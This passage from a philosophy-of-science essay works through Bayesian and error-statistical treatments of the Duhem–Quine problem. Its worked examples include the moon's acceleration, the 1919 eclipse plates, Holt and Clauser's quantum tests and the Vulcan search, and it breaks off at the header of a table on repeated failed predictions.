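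Suppose a lottery has eleven tickets. One would make both h and a true, five would make only h true, and five would make only a true, so h and a each have a prior of 6/11. A friend who has seen the winning ticket says that it is one of seven, three from the h-only group and four from the a-only group. This rules out the ticket that would make both true, so the posterior of h is 3/7 and that of a is 4/7. If the friend had ruled out only that ticket, h and a would each have had a probability of 1/2, which is what Q gives for both.

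The gap between 3/7 and 4/7 is not large, but the probability of h falls from 0.545 to 0.429 while the probability of a *rises* from 0.545 to 0.571. According to Q, both must fall. They don't because the friend's statement gives more information than that h and a are not both true, not because there is anything odd about the lottery.

If Q is meant to describe only the effect of the refutation, it should behave as the theorem says. The fact that h and a are not both true is symmetric between them, so only their priors could make a difference. The theorem is a problem for the further claim that Q is usually a good guide to the posterior. If that were so, the details of experiments would hardly ever affect which hypothesis takes more of the blame. The history of the moon's acceleration suggests otherwise, since with the exchanged priors Newton's theory begins less probable than the auxiliary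 and ends much more probable.

### How close the likelihoods have to be

Strevens had claimed only that P(e|h¬a) and P(e|¬(ha)) are often close, not that they are often exactly equal. Fitelson and Waterman attacked this weaker claim with their Theorem 2. They took "close" to mean that the difference between the two likelihoods is small, but Q can be far from the posterior even when that difference is small.

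They are right about the differences between likelihoods. The likelihood of a precise result is usually small on every hypothesis, so any two of these likelihoods differ by very little. For example, 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by less than 0.01. But the result is then a hundred times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, which makes it strong evidence.

In a reply published the same year, Strevens answered that one must measure closeness by the ratio. Because e can occur only if h and a are not both true, Bayes' theorem gives:

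P(h|e) / Q(h) = P(e|h¬a) / P(e|¬(ha))

If the two likelihoods are within 10% of each other, the posterior of h is within 10% of Q(h). Their absolute size doesn't matter, because the precision of the measurement cancels out of their ratio, as it does out of r.

The reply is correct, and it gives a way to check particular cases. For the moon, with Dorling's original priors, P(e|h¬a) is 0.05 and P(e|¬(ha)) is about 0.044. Their ratio is 1.15, so the posterior of Newton's theory is 15% higher than Q, and whether that counts as close is a matter of judgment.

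The auxiliary needs a separate check, however, because its partial posterior is accurate only if P(e|¬ha) is also close to P(e|¬(ha)). For the moon, P(e|¬ha) is 0.001 and P(e|¬(ha)) is 0.044. The difference is only 0.043, but the second probability is about 44 times the first, so Q(a) is about 44 times too high. Strevens's approximation can therefore be tolerable for the theory but far too inaccurate for the auxiliary in the same example, which is a problem because a solution to the Duhem problem has to divide blame between the two.

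### Comparing the losses

Fitelson and Waterman replied in *Comparative Bayesian Confirmation and the Quine–Duhem Problem* (2007). They conceded that Strevens was right to measure closeness by the ratio, and that Theorem 2, read that way, did not count against his claim. But they did not think this answered their main worry, which was about comparing the effects of e on h and on a. Their revised result, Theorem 3*, moved the dispute to how one should measure the degree to which evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis.

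One can measure how much a hypothesis loses by subtracting the posterior from the prior, dividing the posterior by the prior, or calculating the odds multiplier. If Q is exactly right, the choice doesn't matter, because the hypothesis with the higher prior loses less on all three measures. The measures can disagree if Q is only approximately right.

Suppose h has a prior of 0.80 and a has an independent prior of 0.78. Q then gives 0.468 for h and 0.415 for a. Now suppose the actual result is 4% less probable on h¬a than on the surviving combinations taken together, and 5% more probable on ¬ha. These likelihoods are close by most standards, and the posteriors are 0.450 for h and 0.435 for a.

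| Measure | h | a | Which loses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.350 | 0.345 | a |
| Posterior divided by prior | 0.563 | 0.558 | h |
| Odds multiplier | 0.205 | 0.217 | a |

According to Q, h should lose less on every measure, but it loses less on only one. Which hypothesis the result disconfirmed more therefore depends on the choice of measure, and philosophers disagree about which measure is best. Fitelson had already argued that several well-known Bayesian arguments succeed on some measures and fail on others.

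The problem arises only when the hypotheses start out almost equally probable. With priors of 0.9 and 0.6, the auxiliary still loses more on all three measures when the likelihoods change by 4 or 5%. In the lunar example, the trouble with Q comes from the auxiliary's likelihoods, which are not at all close, rather than from the choice of measure.

Strevens's second property, that h loses less the higher its prior, depends on how the loss is measured. It holds for the ratio of posterior to prior but not for the difference between them. When P(a|h) is 0.6, for example, a prior of 0.5 falls by 0.21 and a prior of 0.1 by only 0.06.

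## The objection that chosen priors can yield any verdict, and separate tests of the auxiliary

Dorling and Strevens disagree about which number measures blame, but both start from probabilities that the scientist supplies. If different probabilities would have shifted the blame, the calculation may not settle where it belongs.

### Mayo's homework problem

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, says that Dorling solved a homework problem. He already knew that astronomers had kept Newton's theory and blamed the tides, and he had to find probabilities from which Bayes' theorem gives that answer. Anyone could do the same for the opposite answer. Exchanging h and a throughout the lunar example gives Newton's theory (h) a prior of 0.6 and the absence of disturbances (a) a prior of 0.9. The likelihood of e is then 0.001 on h and ¬a, and 0.05 on each of the other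 two combinations that e does not rule out. With these values, the probability of Newton's theory falls to 0.003 and that of the auxiliary only to 0.897.

The swap is harder than it sounds because it has to reverse the likelihoods as well as the priors, which changes r from 1/50 to 50. An astronomer who accepted those likelihoods would have to think that a disturbance could hardly ever produce the observed figure if Newton was right, and that rival theories would produce it far more often. Dorling had physical reasons to deny the second claim. He also says that one should choose the inputs without regard to the answer they give.

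But those reasons come from nineteenth-century physics, and Bayes' theorem doesn't require an astronomer to accept them. Mayo states the case for blaming the auxiliary assumption about the tides without using probabilities: there is a lot of evidence for Newton's theory, little for the auxiliary, and no plausible explanation of the result except that the auxiliary is false. If all of that is true, the auxiliary is probably at fault. Dorling's version adds "the astronomer believes that" to each claim and leaves open whether she should believe it.

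The likelihoods are hard to specify even as degrees of belief. By the 1850s every astronomer knew that the moon was accelerating, so each one's actual probability for e was 1. To get a smaller number, Dorling asks what odds a typical non-Newtonian would have accepted on the correct figure before anyone had discovered the effect. Mayo says she has no idea what those odds would be, and she doesn't see why they should matter to someone who already knows the result.

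She also objects to the probability of e if h is false, because ¬h, known as the catchall hypothesis, includes every rival that nobody has thought of yet. In her 1996 chapter, Mayo quotes Wesley Salmon, who thought this probability intractable because estimating it would mean predicting the future of science. Salmon proposed comparing two named theories at a time, so that the catchall cancels out. The astronomer then learns how Newton's theory compares with one rival, but not how probable Newton's theory is.

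Abner Shimony advised giving hypotheses fairly low priors, to leave room for unknown alternatives. Dorling leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives to Newton. Suppose an astronomer follows Shimony, gives h only 0.5, and divides the rest equally between known and unknown rivals. She keeps Dorling's likelihood of 0.001 for the known rivals. She has no idea whether the unknown ones would speed up the moon, so she gives them an even chance of the right kind of effect and a 1/20 chance that it is the right size, which makes their likelihood 0.025. The likelihood of e on ¬h and a is then 0.013. With the auxiliary at 0.6 as before, the probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.5 to 0.42 and that of the auxiliary falls to 0.16. She still puts most of the blame on the assumption about the tides, but the theory's loss is no longer negligible, and nearly all of the 0.013 comes from her guess about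 the unknown rivals.

Some Bayesians accept part of this criticism. According to Mayo, John Earman called Dorling's solution a "highly qualified success for Bayesianism". He thought it represented Duhem's problem in an illuminating way but did not solve it. In 1993 John Worrall made criticisms similar to Mayo's, and Laudan (1997) calls the Bayesian treatment "no solution at all". Sober, citing Earman, objects that if the probabilities are only personal degrees of belief, the calculation gives nobody a reason to blame one assumption rather than the other.

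### What the Bayesian replies leave open

A personalist can answer that Bayes' theorem limits what a person can consistently do with the inputs but was never meant to supply them. Dorling illustrates this limit with an invented story about the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

Tycho thinks his own theory, on which the earth stands still, is twice as probable as Copernicus's. He ignores all other theories, so he gives his own a probability of 2/3. A new telescope is about to show whether the mountains on the moon stand upright. Copernicus's theory makes this practically certain. Tycho expects the moon's motion to make them lean, so he gives upright mountains a probability of only 1/4 on his theory. His overall probability for upright mountains is therefore 1/2, and if he sees them, he should lower the probability of his theory to 1/3.

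Suppose an opponent knows that Tycho will refuse. Before the observation, the opponent bets $100 at 5 to 1 that the mountains are upright *and* Tycho's theory is true, and $200 at even money that the mountains are not upright. Tycho thinks both bets are fair. If the mountains are not upright, the opponent finishes $100 ahead. If they are upright, the opponent bets another $200, at 2 to 1, that Tycho's theory is false. Tycho thinks this bet is fair too, because he still gives his theory a probability of 2/3. The opponent again finishes $100 ahead, whether the theory is true or false.

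A personalist can criticize someone who admits in advance that a result would count against his theory and then doesn't lower his confidence in the theory when the result occurs. But Tycho could have avoided this criticism by also assigning upright mountains a probability of 1 on his own theory, and the betting argument doesn't show that 1/4 was a better estimate.

Dorling's appeal to robustness suggests that astronomers who disagreed about the inputs would still mostly have blamed the assumption about the tides. But Dorling estimated the range of reasonable inputs himself, and as a personalist he cannot say that an astronomer whose inputs fall outside it is wrong, only that she is unusual.

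Another common reply is that enough evidence eventually outweighs differences in the priors. If two people agree on the likelihoods, evidence that divides the odds on h by 10,000 brings both their probabilities for h below 1 in 1,000, even if one started at 0.9 and the other at 0.1.

In a Duhem case, though, people who disagree about h often disagree about the likelihoods too. Suppose two scientists both give h a probability of 0.9 and then watch a series of failed predictions, each involving a different auxiliary that they trust to degree 0.6. The one who thinks r is 1 each time considers h improbable after three failures, while the one who thinks r is 1/50 needs 75. They should converge in the end, but few disputes last long enough for that. According to Mayo, Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists often do come to agree, but that social pressure might explain their agreement as well as evidence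 does.

Strevens more modestly tries to show that Bayesian reasoning behaves well under fairly weak assumptions. His partial posterior, Q(h), doesn't depend on what unknown rivals would predict, but it does depend on the prior of h, and therefore on how much probability those rivals should get.

Howson (1997), in *Error Probabilities in Error*, instead criticizes Mayo's reliance on error probabilities, which measure how often a test would mislead its users. He claims that a simple counterexample shows her rule of inference to be unsound, and he argues that after a test, people want to know how probable the hypothesis is. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, restates one of his examples in terms of a college admissions test. Students who are ready for college always pass, as do 5% of those who aren't. Mary passes, but she comes from a population in which 999 students in 1,000 aren't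 ready.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability that Mary isn't ready is still 0.98 after she passes. Mayo objects that a pass can hardly indicate a lack of readiness, and that under Howson's analysis Mary has no chance to show that she is ready. If she had come from a population in which half the students were ready, the probability that she wasn't ready would have been only 0.05 after the same pass.

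The odds multiplier removes much of this disagreement. The pass multiplied the odds that Mary was ready by 20, raising the probability from 0.001 to about 0.02. So a Bayesian can agree with Mayo that the pass is strong evidence of readiness, but add that it wasn't strong enough to overcome such a low prior. Howson is right about what to believe if Mary is a random member of that population. But his 0.999 is a frequency, which anyone could check by assessing more students. There is no population of universes in which to count how often Newton's theory is true, so the example doesn't justify the kind of prior Mayo objected to.

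### Mayo's alternative

Mayo argues that scientists should test the auxiliary itself, whatever they think of the theory. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who can't take a patient apart as a watchmaker takes apart a watch. Mayo accepts the comparison, but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other illness that might explain the symptoms or estimating their probabilities.

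On her definition, a hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Suppose researchers find more lung cancer among people exposed to some substance, and an excess that large would occur only 1% of the time if the substance were harmless. The claim that the substance raises the risk has then passed a severe test. The 1% is an error probability, which is a property of the test and not the probability that the substance is harmless.

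If the researchers find no excess of lung cancer, one of them may search the data for an excess of some other illness. The excess he finds may fit his revised hypothesis perfectly, but if he tests 20 unrelated illnesses, each at the 1% level, the chance of finding at least one excess is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, even if the substance is harmless.

After a failed prediction, then, a scientist is justified in blaming the auxiliary only if it has failed a test that a sound auxiliary would very probably have passed. Her confidence in the theory is not a reason to blame the auxiliary. She also can't blame the theory until she has good evidence that the auxiliary is sound, so she may have to leave the blame unassigned.

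By this standard, astronomers in the 1850s were right not to reject Newton's theory, because nobody had ruled out a disturbance. But Mayo thinks Dorling's posterior of 0.003 for the auxiliary is too low, since it would make the discrepancy near proof that a disturbance was at work. Her criticism fits the history quite well, given how long astronomers waited for conclusive evidence that the earth was slowing.

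Laudan thinks Mayo's treatment is closer to right than the Bayesian one, but he worries that it also faces the problem of the catchall. Judging whether a test is severe requires knowing how probable a pass would be if the hypothesis were false, and it might be false in indefinitely many ways. Mayo answers that a narrow question has few possible answers. If the hypothesis is that some factor caused at least half of an effect, the alternative is that it caused less than half. This reply is convincing for hypotheses about a mirror or a thermometer, but less so for a theory of gravity. Mayo denies, however, that solving Duhem's problem requires a severe test of a large-scale theory.

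### The 1919 eclipse plates

Her main example is the eclipse of 29 May 1919. General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight twice as much as Newton's law of gravity implied. Astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and compared their positions with those in photographs taken at night. At Sobral, in Brazil, the smaller of their two telescopes gave Einstein's value, and the larger gave a value close to Newton's.

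The astronomers rejected the larger telescope's plates. When they developed four of them at 3 a.m. on 30 May, they found a serious change of focus and attributed it to the sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly. To measure the bending of starlight, they needed to know the change of focus between the eclipse plates and the night plates to within 0.03 mm, because a small error in scale quickly becomes as large as the effect. Mayo stresses that this argument for rejecting the plates relied on well-understood principles of measurement, and that Newton's many defenders would have attacked it if they could. The argument shows why these plates couldn't count against Einstein, though not that a sound mirror would have given his value.

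Newton's defenders had to meet the same standard. For about three years they proposed other causes for the bending, such as cool air in the moon's shadow acting as a lens. Critics replied that this required a sharp drop in temperature, which nobody had observed, and that the effect would have been far too small anyway. Sir Oliver Lodge was a spiritualist who believed he communicated with his dead son through a Newtonian ether. His confidence in Newton may well have been high enough that, by Dorling's calculation, an auxiliary was to blame, but other scientists did not treat his confidence as evidence for the alternatives he proposed.

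Dorling analyses the plates by comparing the two theories directly. The telescopes gave conflicting results, so at least one was inaccurate whichever theory was true. Heat was more likely to distort the larger mirror, and the distortion would have moved the star images from Einstein's positions towards Newton's or beyond. It was hard to think of anything that would have moved the smaller telescope's images from Newton's positions towards Einstein's. The two telescopes' results were therefore much more probable if Einstein was right.

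Dorling says that there was no direct evidence at the time that the larger mirror had distorted. The note of 30 May is evidence of exactly that, and it strengthens his case. Suppose an astronomer initially gives a 0.1 chance to a distorted large mirror and 0.01 to a comparable fault in the smaller telescope. If either fault was equally likely to imitate the other theory's value, the conflicting results favour Einstein by:

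(0.1 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.9) = 11

Suppose a change of focus like the one they found was 18 times as probable with a distorted mirror as with a sound one. Together the results and the note favour Einstein by a factor of 11 × 18 = 198. These numbers are illustrative, but the 18 depends on how mirrors behave, so a Newtonian could accept it as readily as anyone else.

### How a second apparatus moved the blame

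Holt's test of quantum theory is a harder case for Mayo, because nobody found the fault. On Dorling's figures, Holt's failure to find the correlations that quantum theory predicts had left the theory with a probability of 0.14. Clauser examined Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got the same result when he used it. But he found the correlations with his own set-up, which differed in details that seemed unimportant.

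Dorling supposes that the experimenters gave only 0.5 to the adequacy of Clauser's apparatus, and that his early results still had a 1% chance of being a random fluctuation. If quantum theory is true and the apparatus is adequate, the result has a likelihood of 1. Otherwise it has a likelihood of 0.01. The odds multiplier for quantum theory is:

(1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) / 0.01 = 50.5

This raises the odds from 0.164 to 8.3, a probability of 0.89.

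| | Quantum theory | Holt's apparatus adequate | Clauser's apparatus adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either experiment | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| After Holt's result | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| After Clauser's result | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Dorling's final figure for Holt's apparatus is about 7%, but his inputs yield 8.6%. The apparatus that was less trusted at first ends up more credible because an insensitive instrument can easily miss real correlations but will rarely produce correlations that aren't there.

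Dorling chose these assumptions to make the case as paradoxical as possible, and only suspects that they are close to the truth. The answer is sensitive to some of them. If a random fluctuation had a 10% chance of producing Clauser's result, instead of 1%, the probability of quantum theory would rise to only 0.47. If Clauser's inspection had first raised confidence in Holt's apparatus from 0.8 to 0.95, the probability of quantum theory would end at 0.67. The 1% figure is the kind of error probability that Mayo relies on, and experimenters can reduce it by collecting more data, so at least this input needn't remain a matter of opinion.

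Mayo could say that Clauser's inspection was not a severe test, since he missed whatever was wrong, and that the experimenters should have suspended judgement about Holt's apparatus until someone found the fault. But she could hardly count Clauser's own experiment as a separate test of the apparatus, because it discredits the apparatus only by making quantum theory more probable. In this case, then, the blame depended on what people thought of the theory.

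### Sober's comparison of likelihoods

Sober avoids priors by comparing only likelihoods. In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, he gives the probability of Newton's theory, given that there are seven planets, as an example of a quantity that is hard to interpret objectively. He relies instead on the Law of Likelihood, which says that a result favours one hypothesis over another if the result is more probable under the first than under the second. The ratio of these two likelihoods measures how strongly the result favours the first hypothesis.

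The rule, applied to Dorling's likelihoods for the moon, puts the blame on the auxiliary without using any priors. The observed acceleration is more probable with a disturbance than without one, both if Newton's theory is true (0.05 against 0) and if it is false (0.05 against 0.001). The rule supports a much weaker conclusion about Newton's theory. If there is a disturbance, the acceleration is equally probable whether the theory is true or false. If there isn't, the acceleration refutes the theory but is very improbable on the rivals as well. Mayo can reverse the verdict on the auxiliary by exchanging the likelihoods, but not by exchanging the priors. Sober himself would probably object to the figure of 0.001, because it averages over many rivals and there may be no objective way to weight them.

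Likelihoods also can't always separate two explanations. Suppose a surveyor measures a triangle and finds that its angles add up to more than 180°. Space may be curved, or it may be flat while some universal force distorts her measurements. If the result is equally probable on both, it isn't evidence for one over the other. Sober concedes that Quine's holism is right about such cases, but thinks they are rare in science.

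Scientists often prevent ties by calibrating their instruments first. In Sober's tuberculosis example, the company in Madison tried its kit on 1,000 people known to be ill and 1,000 known to be healthy. Counting Newman's positive result as false would raise the estimated rate of false positives only from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,001, so the result is evidence about whether Newman has tuberculosis and barely changes the estimate of the kit's reliability. Galileo similarly tested his telescope on the flags of approaching ships and inscriptions on distant buildings before he looked at Jupiter. He didn't need a prior probability that Jupiter had moons, although Sober notes that a telescope reliable at a few miles might not be reliable for planets.

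The method needs a supplement for hypotheses with adjustable parameters. The hypothesis that pressure rises in a straight line with temperature covers infinitely many lines, and its likelihood depends on how probable each line is. For such hypotheses, Sober uses the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data. In one common form, the score is the logarithm of the model's likelihood at its best-fitting parameter values, minus the number of adjustable parameters. Subtracting the number of parameters corrects for overfitting, in which a model with more parameters fits accidents of the old data and then predicts new data badly.

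Biologists can use such scores to compare family trees. One tree groups chimpanzees most closely with humans, and another groups them most closely with gorillas. Neither tree predicts DNA data without an auxiliary model of how DNA changes. If one tree scores better under every such model, the data favour that tree even if they don't show which model is best.

A scientist can't use either method to work out how confident she should be in the core hypothesis after the failure. Sober also doesn't think a solution has to include advice on whether to look for a new theory or a new auxiliary. He says nothing in the data on Uranus and Mercury indicated that a new planet would explain Uranus's orbit while Mercury's would require general relativity.

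### Separate tests in Bayesian terms

A Bayesian can treat a separate test of the auxiliary as another piece of evidence. After the thermometer read 103, the student put the probability that the bottle held pure water at 0.174 and blamed the label, while her teacher put it at 0.839 and blamed the thermometer. Suppose they then check the thermometer in melting ice. An accurate thermometer passes this check 95% of the time and a faulty one 5% of the time, whatever is in the bottle. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the thermometer is accurate by 19, and a failure divides them by 19.

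| | Probability of pure water after the 103 reading | If the thermometer then fails in ice | If it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.174 | 0.673 | 0.012 |
| Teacher | 0.839 | 0.981 | 0.224 |

They now agree about what to blame, whatever the result of the check. This gives Mayo much of what she wants, because the strength of the new evidence about the thermometer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the bottle.

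The two approaches treat a very confident believer differently. On the Bayesian account, someone who began with a probability of 0.999 that the water was pure would still be at 0.74 after the thermometer passed its check, and a second, independent pass would bring him down to 0.13. On Mayo's account, his initial confidence makes no difference if the first check was severe. Disregarding it is an advantage if he is merely stubborn, but a drawback if he has good reason to be confident, such as having distilled the water himself.

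Mayo's treatment of searches is harder to put in Bayesian terms. She quotes Howson and Urbach as saying that how a person came to accept some evidence is irrelevant to the support it gives. For Mayo, a researcher who looked through 20 illnesses to find one excess has a weaker case than one who predicted it, even if the figures for that illness are identical. Bayesians can often reach a similar conclusion by including the whole search in the evidence, or by giving a low prior to each of the 20 possible effects. But they have to know about the search and include it in the analysis, which is partly why Mayo argues that they need a separate account of how people learn their evidence.

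Sometimes nobody can carry out the separate test. Astronomers in the 1850s had no conclusive way to check whether the earth was slowing down, and Mayo would have advised them to leave the blame unassigned. But an astronomer deciding whether to spend ten years on a rival to Newton's theory would still have needed some estimate of whether Newton's theory was true, and she would have had to base it on her priors and her best guess at what the rivals predicted.

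## When replacing an auxiliary rescues a theory, and what repeated rescues cost

An astronomer who blames an auxiliary assumption for a failed prediction still has to explain the result. When Uranus deviated from its calculated orbit, Newton's defenders could say that their list of planets was incomplete. But to predict where Uranus would go next, they needed a new assumption, that a planet of a specific mass lay in a specific place. We write a′ for such a replacement.

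A replacement is *ad hoc* if someone chooses it because it reconciles the core hypothesis, h, with the contrary result. Many writers use the term as a criticism, but they disagree about what the fault is. In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler reports one prominent view that ad hoc hypotheses lack independent empirical support, and another that calling something ad hoc is a subjective judgement. He prefers an account based on coherence.

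### The price of a replacement

Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, explains the fault in Bayesian terms. Adding a′ to h usually makes the contrary result, e, much more probable. But h and a′ together have a lower prior probability than h alone, unless h already guarantees a′. Wilcox calls this the likelihood-prior trade-off and reserves "ad hoc" for rescues that fail.

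His everyday example comes from the comedian Bill Hicks, who said he had asked a man who believed the earth was 12,000 years old about dinosaur fossils. The man answered that God had put them there to test our faith, which would explain the fossils perfectly. But suppose that before hearing of any fossils, the man had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that God would plant them on a young earth, and that they could not get there any other way. If fossils had a probability of 0.5 on an old earth, learning of them divides his odds on a young earth by 500.

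The man can't avoid this loss by thinking of the explanation afterwards, because the likelihood of e on h and ¬a is already an average over all the possible replacements:

P(e | h¬a) = P(e | ha₁)P(a₁ | h¬a) + P(e | ha₂)P(a₂ | h¬a) + …

A replacement auxiliary that makes the result certain contributes only its own probability to the total probability of the result. Naming the replacement therefore doesn't change that total if the person had already allowed for it.

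People often haven't allowed for the replacement auxiliary in advance. An astronomer who has never considered tidal friction may underestimate how probable the moon's acceleration is given Newton's theory. Learning about tidal friction gives her a good reason to raise that estimate, and with it her probability for the theory. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine by how much, because she has learned of a possibility she had overlooked, not of a new observation.

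### Neptune and Vulcan

Howson and Urbach deny that a hypothesis is any worse because someone proposed it purely to save a theory. Their counterexample is Neptune, which astronomers proposed for that reason and then found. *Howson and Urbach vs Popper* (2018), a post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, replies that this example doesn't count against Karl Popper, one of their targets. Popper accepted a new auxiliary if it made the whole system more testable, as an undiscovered planet did. He objected to auxiliaries like the FitzGerald–Lorentz contraction. Physicists had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and FitzGerald and Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide this motion.

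The reply is fair to Popper, but his rule doesn't separate Neptune from Vulcan, the planet that Leverrier proposed in 1859 to explain Mercury's orbit. Astronomers could look for Vulcan too. Testability is a reason to investigate a proposal, but not to believe it.

Howson and Urbach judge a replacement auxiliary by its probability given the evidence, P(a′|e). Since h and a′ together can't be more probable than a′ alone, a repaired theory that depends on an improbable replacement is itself improbable. This explains what is wrong with the planted-fossils hypothesis without a special rule against ad hoc hypotheses.

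Strevens finds the criterion inadequate and instead compares how probable h and the original auxiliary, a, were before the failure. He calls the rescue *glorious* if h was more probable and *desperate* if a was. The distinction follows from his partial posterior, Q(h), under which the more probable of the two always keeps more of its probability. With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for a, h is probably still true after the refutation, so it is reasonable to look for a new auxiliary. With the priors swapped, anyone who looks for one is probably trying to save a false theory.

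This distinction adds something, since a replacement can be improbable only because it is specific. In 1846 an astronomer could have been nearly sure that an unknown planet was disturbing Uranus and still have thought it improbable that the planet lay within a degree of one particular point. By Howson and Urbach's criterion, Newton's theory combined with that position was improbable, yet the theory was in no trouble and the search was well worth making. But Strevens's distinction takes no account of the replacement itself, so a rescue can be glorious in his sense even when the particular a′ proposed is absurd.

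Vulcan is a good test of both criteria. The numbers below are invented to show how the verdict changes. Suppose an astronomer in the 1850s gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.95. She gives 0.8 to the auxiliary that there is no unseen matter near the sun, 0.1 to a single planet there, and 0.1 to some other unseen matter, such as a ring of small bodies. If there is a planet or other matter, she gives Mercury's extra motion a likelihood of 0.05, whether or not Newton's theory is true. If there is neither, the motion has a likelihood of 0 on Newton's theory and 0.01 on its rivals. She then learns that a search for the planet and another for the other matter both found nothing. Each search had a 1 in 100 chance of missing its object if it was there.

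| What the astronomer knows | Newton's theory | Vulcan | Other unseen matter | Nothing unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Mercury's discrepancy | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| After the discrepancy | 0.913 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.038 |
| After the search for Vulcan | 0.880 | 0.009 | 0.917 | 0.073 |
| After the search for other matter | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

In 1859 both criteria favor Vulcan. It has nearly an even chance of existing, and the rescue is glorious because 0.95 is more than 0.8. Once observers have searched for the planet, its probability falls to about 0.01, so it fails Howson and Urbach's criterion. But Newton's theory loses little probability, because the other unseen matter could still explain the failed prediction. The blame falls on the theory only after observers have failed to find that matter too.

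Whether a rescue is glorious or desperate, in Strevens's terms, depends on when one judges it. If the astronomer had known about both searches before she heard about Mercury, her probability for "nothing unseen" would already have been 0.9975, which is higher than 0.95, so the same rescue would have been desperate. Her final probability for Newton's theory would still have been 0.19, because the order of the evidence does not affect it. The label is therefore useful only if she works it out again from everything else she knows. Someone who called the search for Vulcan glorious in 1859 could not still rely on that verdict fifty years later.

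Leverrier could not have used either criterion to tell beforehand that he would be right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. The search separated the two cases. Even if an undiscovered planet existed somewhere along the zodiac, the chance that it would lie within a degree of the predicted point by luck was about 2 in 360. If the Newtonian calculation had an even chance of being that accurate, finding Neptune there raised the odds of the Newtonian explanation at least 90-fold relative to any explanation on which the planet's position was a coincidence. A law of gravity close to Newton's would have led astronomers to much the same place, so the discovery didn't count against such a law. Searches can also be unreliable. Gershman recounts that many astronomers reported seeing the planet Vulcan, and that Leverrier died convinced it existed.

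### When resistance to a contrary result is rational

Geoffrey Hellman's *Bayes and Beyond* (1997) gives a Bayesian explanation of why reasonably successful theories have what Lakatos called a protective belt of auxiliaries. Such a belt can form without anyone deciding to protect the theory, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a theory starts with a probability of 0.5 and passes three tests, each involving a different auxiliary with a prior of 0.6. If the theory and the auxiliary are both true, the predicted result is certain; otherwise its probability is 0.1. Each success multiplies the odds on the theory by (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.1 = 6.4, so after three its probability is 0.996. A fourth test involves a new auxiliary, whose probability is still 0.6 because the earlier tests didn't involve it. If that test fails, and the failure is as probable under the theory's rivals as it is under the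 theory with a false auxiliary, the theory falls only to 0.991, while the auxiliary falls to 0.006.

The theory takes part in every test and each auxiliary in only one, so support accumulates for the theory. On this account, the theory's protective belt reflects its good record. Someone whose theory has no such record isn't entitled to protect it in the same way, even if she is just as confident.

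In *How to never be wrong*, a review of psychological research, Gershman extends this reasoning from scientists to everyone else. Psychologists often attribute people's resistance to contrary evidence to motivated reasoning, in which they believe what suits them. Gershman argues that a perfectly rational person would also resist it if she had a strong prior belief in the central hypothesis and favoured auxiliaries that make the surprising result highly probable.

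Gershman thinks that people's informal theories of the world tend to meet the second condition because people expect only a few explanations to be plausible in any situation, and expect a true explanation to produce its effects nearly every time. In one of the experiments he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause that worked only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. The evidence that people expect few plausible explanations is less consistent. One study he mentions found a preference for causes that nearly always produce their effects, but not for a small number of causes.

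Some of the experiments fit Gershman's argument well. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies, one showing that it deterred crime and one showing that it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. Gershman describes a later Bayesian analysis by Alan Jern and colleagues, in which readers consider that the researchers may be biased. A supporter who reads the unfavourable study may conclude mainly that its researchers were biased.

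Gershman and three colleagues tested the idea more directly. Their subjects played prospectors choosing between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. Some subjects knew that a tycoon sometimes secretly replaced the contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Rocks were the more informative outcome in the tycoon's version, because the tycoon never put them there. Subjects did learn more from bad results in that version than in the bandit's, so how much they blamed the mine for rocks depended on their auxiliary assumption about who might have interfered. But they also had an overall bias towards learning from good results, which the instructions don't explain.

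The weakest part of the argument is the step from favouring a few auxiliaries to expecting the result. Gershman's formula assumes that e has a likelihood of about 1 on h and ¬a. Suppose someone thinks that if her auxiliary is false, exactly one of ten equally probable replacements is true, and that only one of the ten would have produced e. Once she sees e, she can be sure which replacement to adopt, but the likelihood of e on h and ¬a was still only 0.1. If the rivals to h made e certain whenever the auxiliary was true, r, which compares how well the rivals and the core hypothesis explain the result, would be 10 instead of 1. With priors of 0.9 for h and 0.6 for the auxiliary, and e equally probable on h and on ¬h when the auxiliary is false, the probability of h would fall to 0.36, whereas Gershman's formula gives 0.783. Someone who judges the likelihood after choosing the best replacement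 will therefore greatly overestimate how well her theory has survived.

Gershman says that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and that whether people are rational in this way is an unresolved empirical question. His argument does show that resistance alone doesn't prove irrationality. To distinguish rational resistance from motivated reasoning, one would need to know a person's likelihoods and their probabilities for the auxiliary before the result, and few of the studies measured these.

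### What repeated failures cost

A rescue that is reasonable once may not be reasonable several times. Suppose h starts at 0.9 and meets a series of failed predictions, each involving a fresh auxiliary with a prior of 0.6, independent of h and of the other auxiliaries. Suppose also that e is equally probable on h and on ¬h whenever the auxiliary is false. Each failure then multiplies the odds on h by:

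1 / (1 + 1.5r)

The odds start at 9. If r is 1, the multiplier is 0.4, and the odds go from 9 to 3.6, 1.44 and 0.576.

| Number of failures | Probability of h if r = 1 | If r = 1/2 | If r = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
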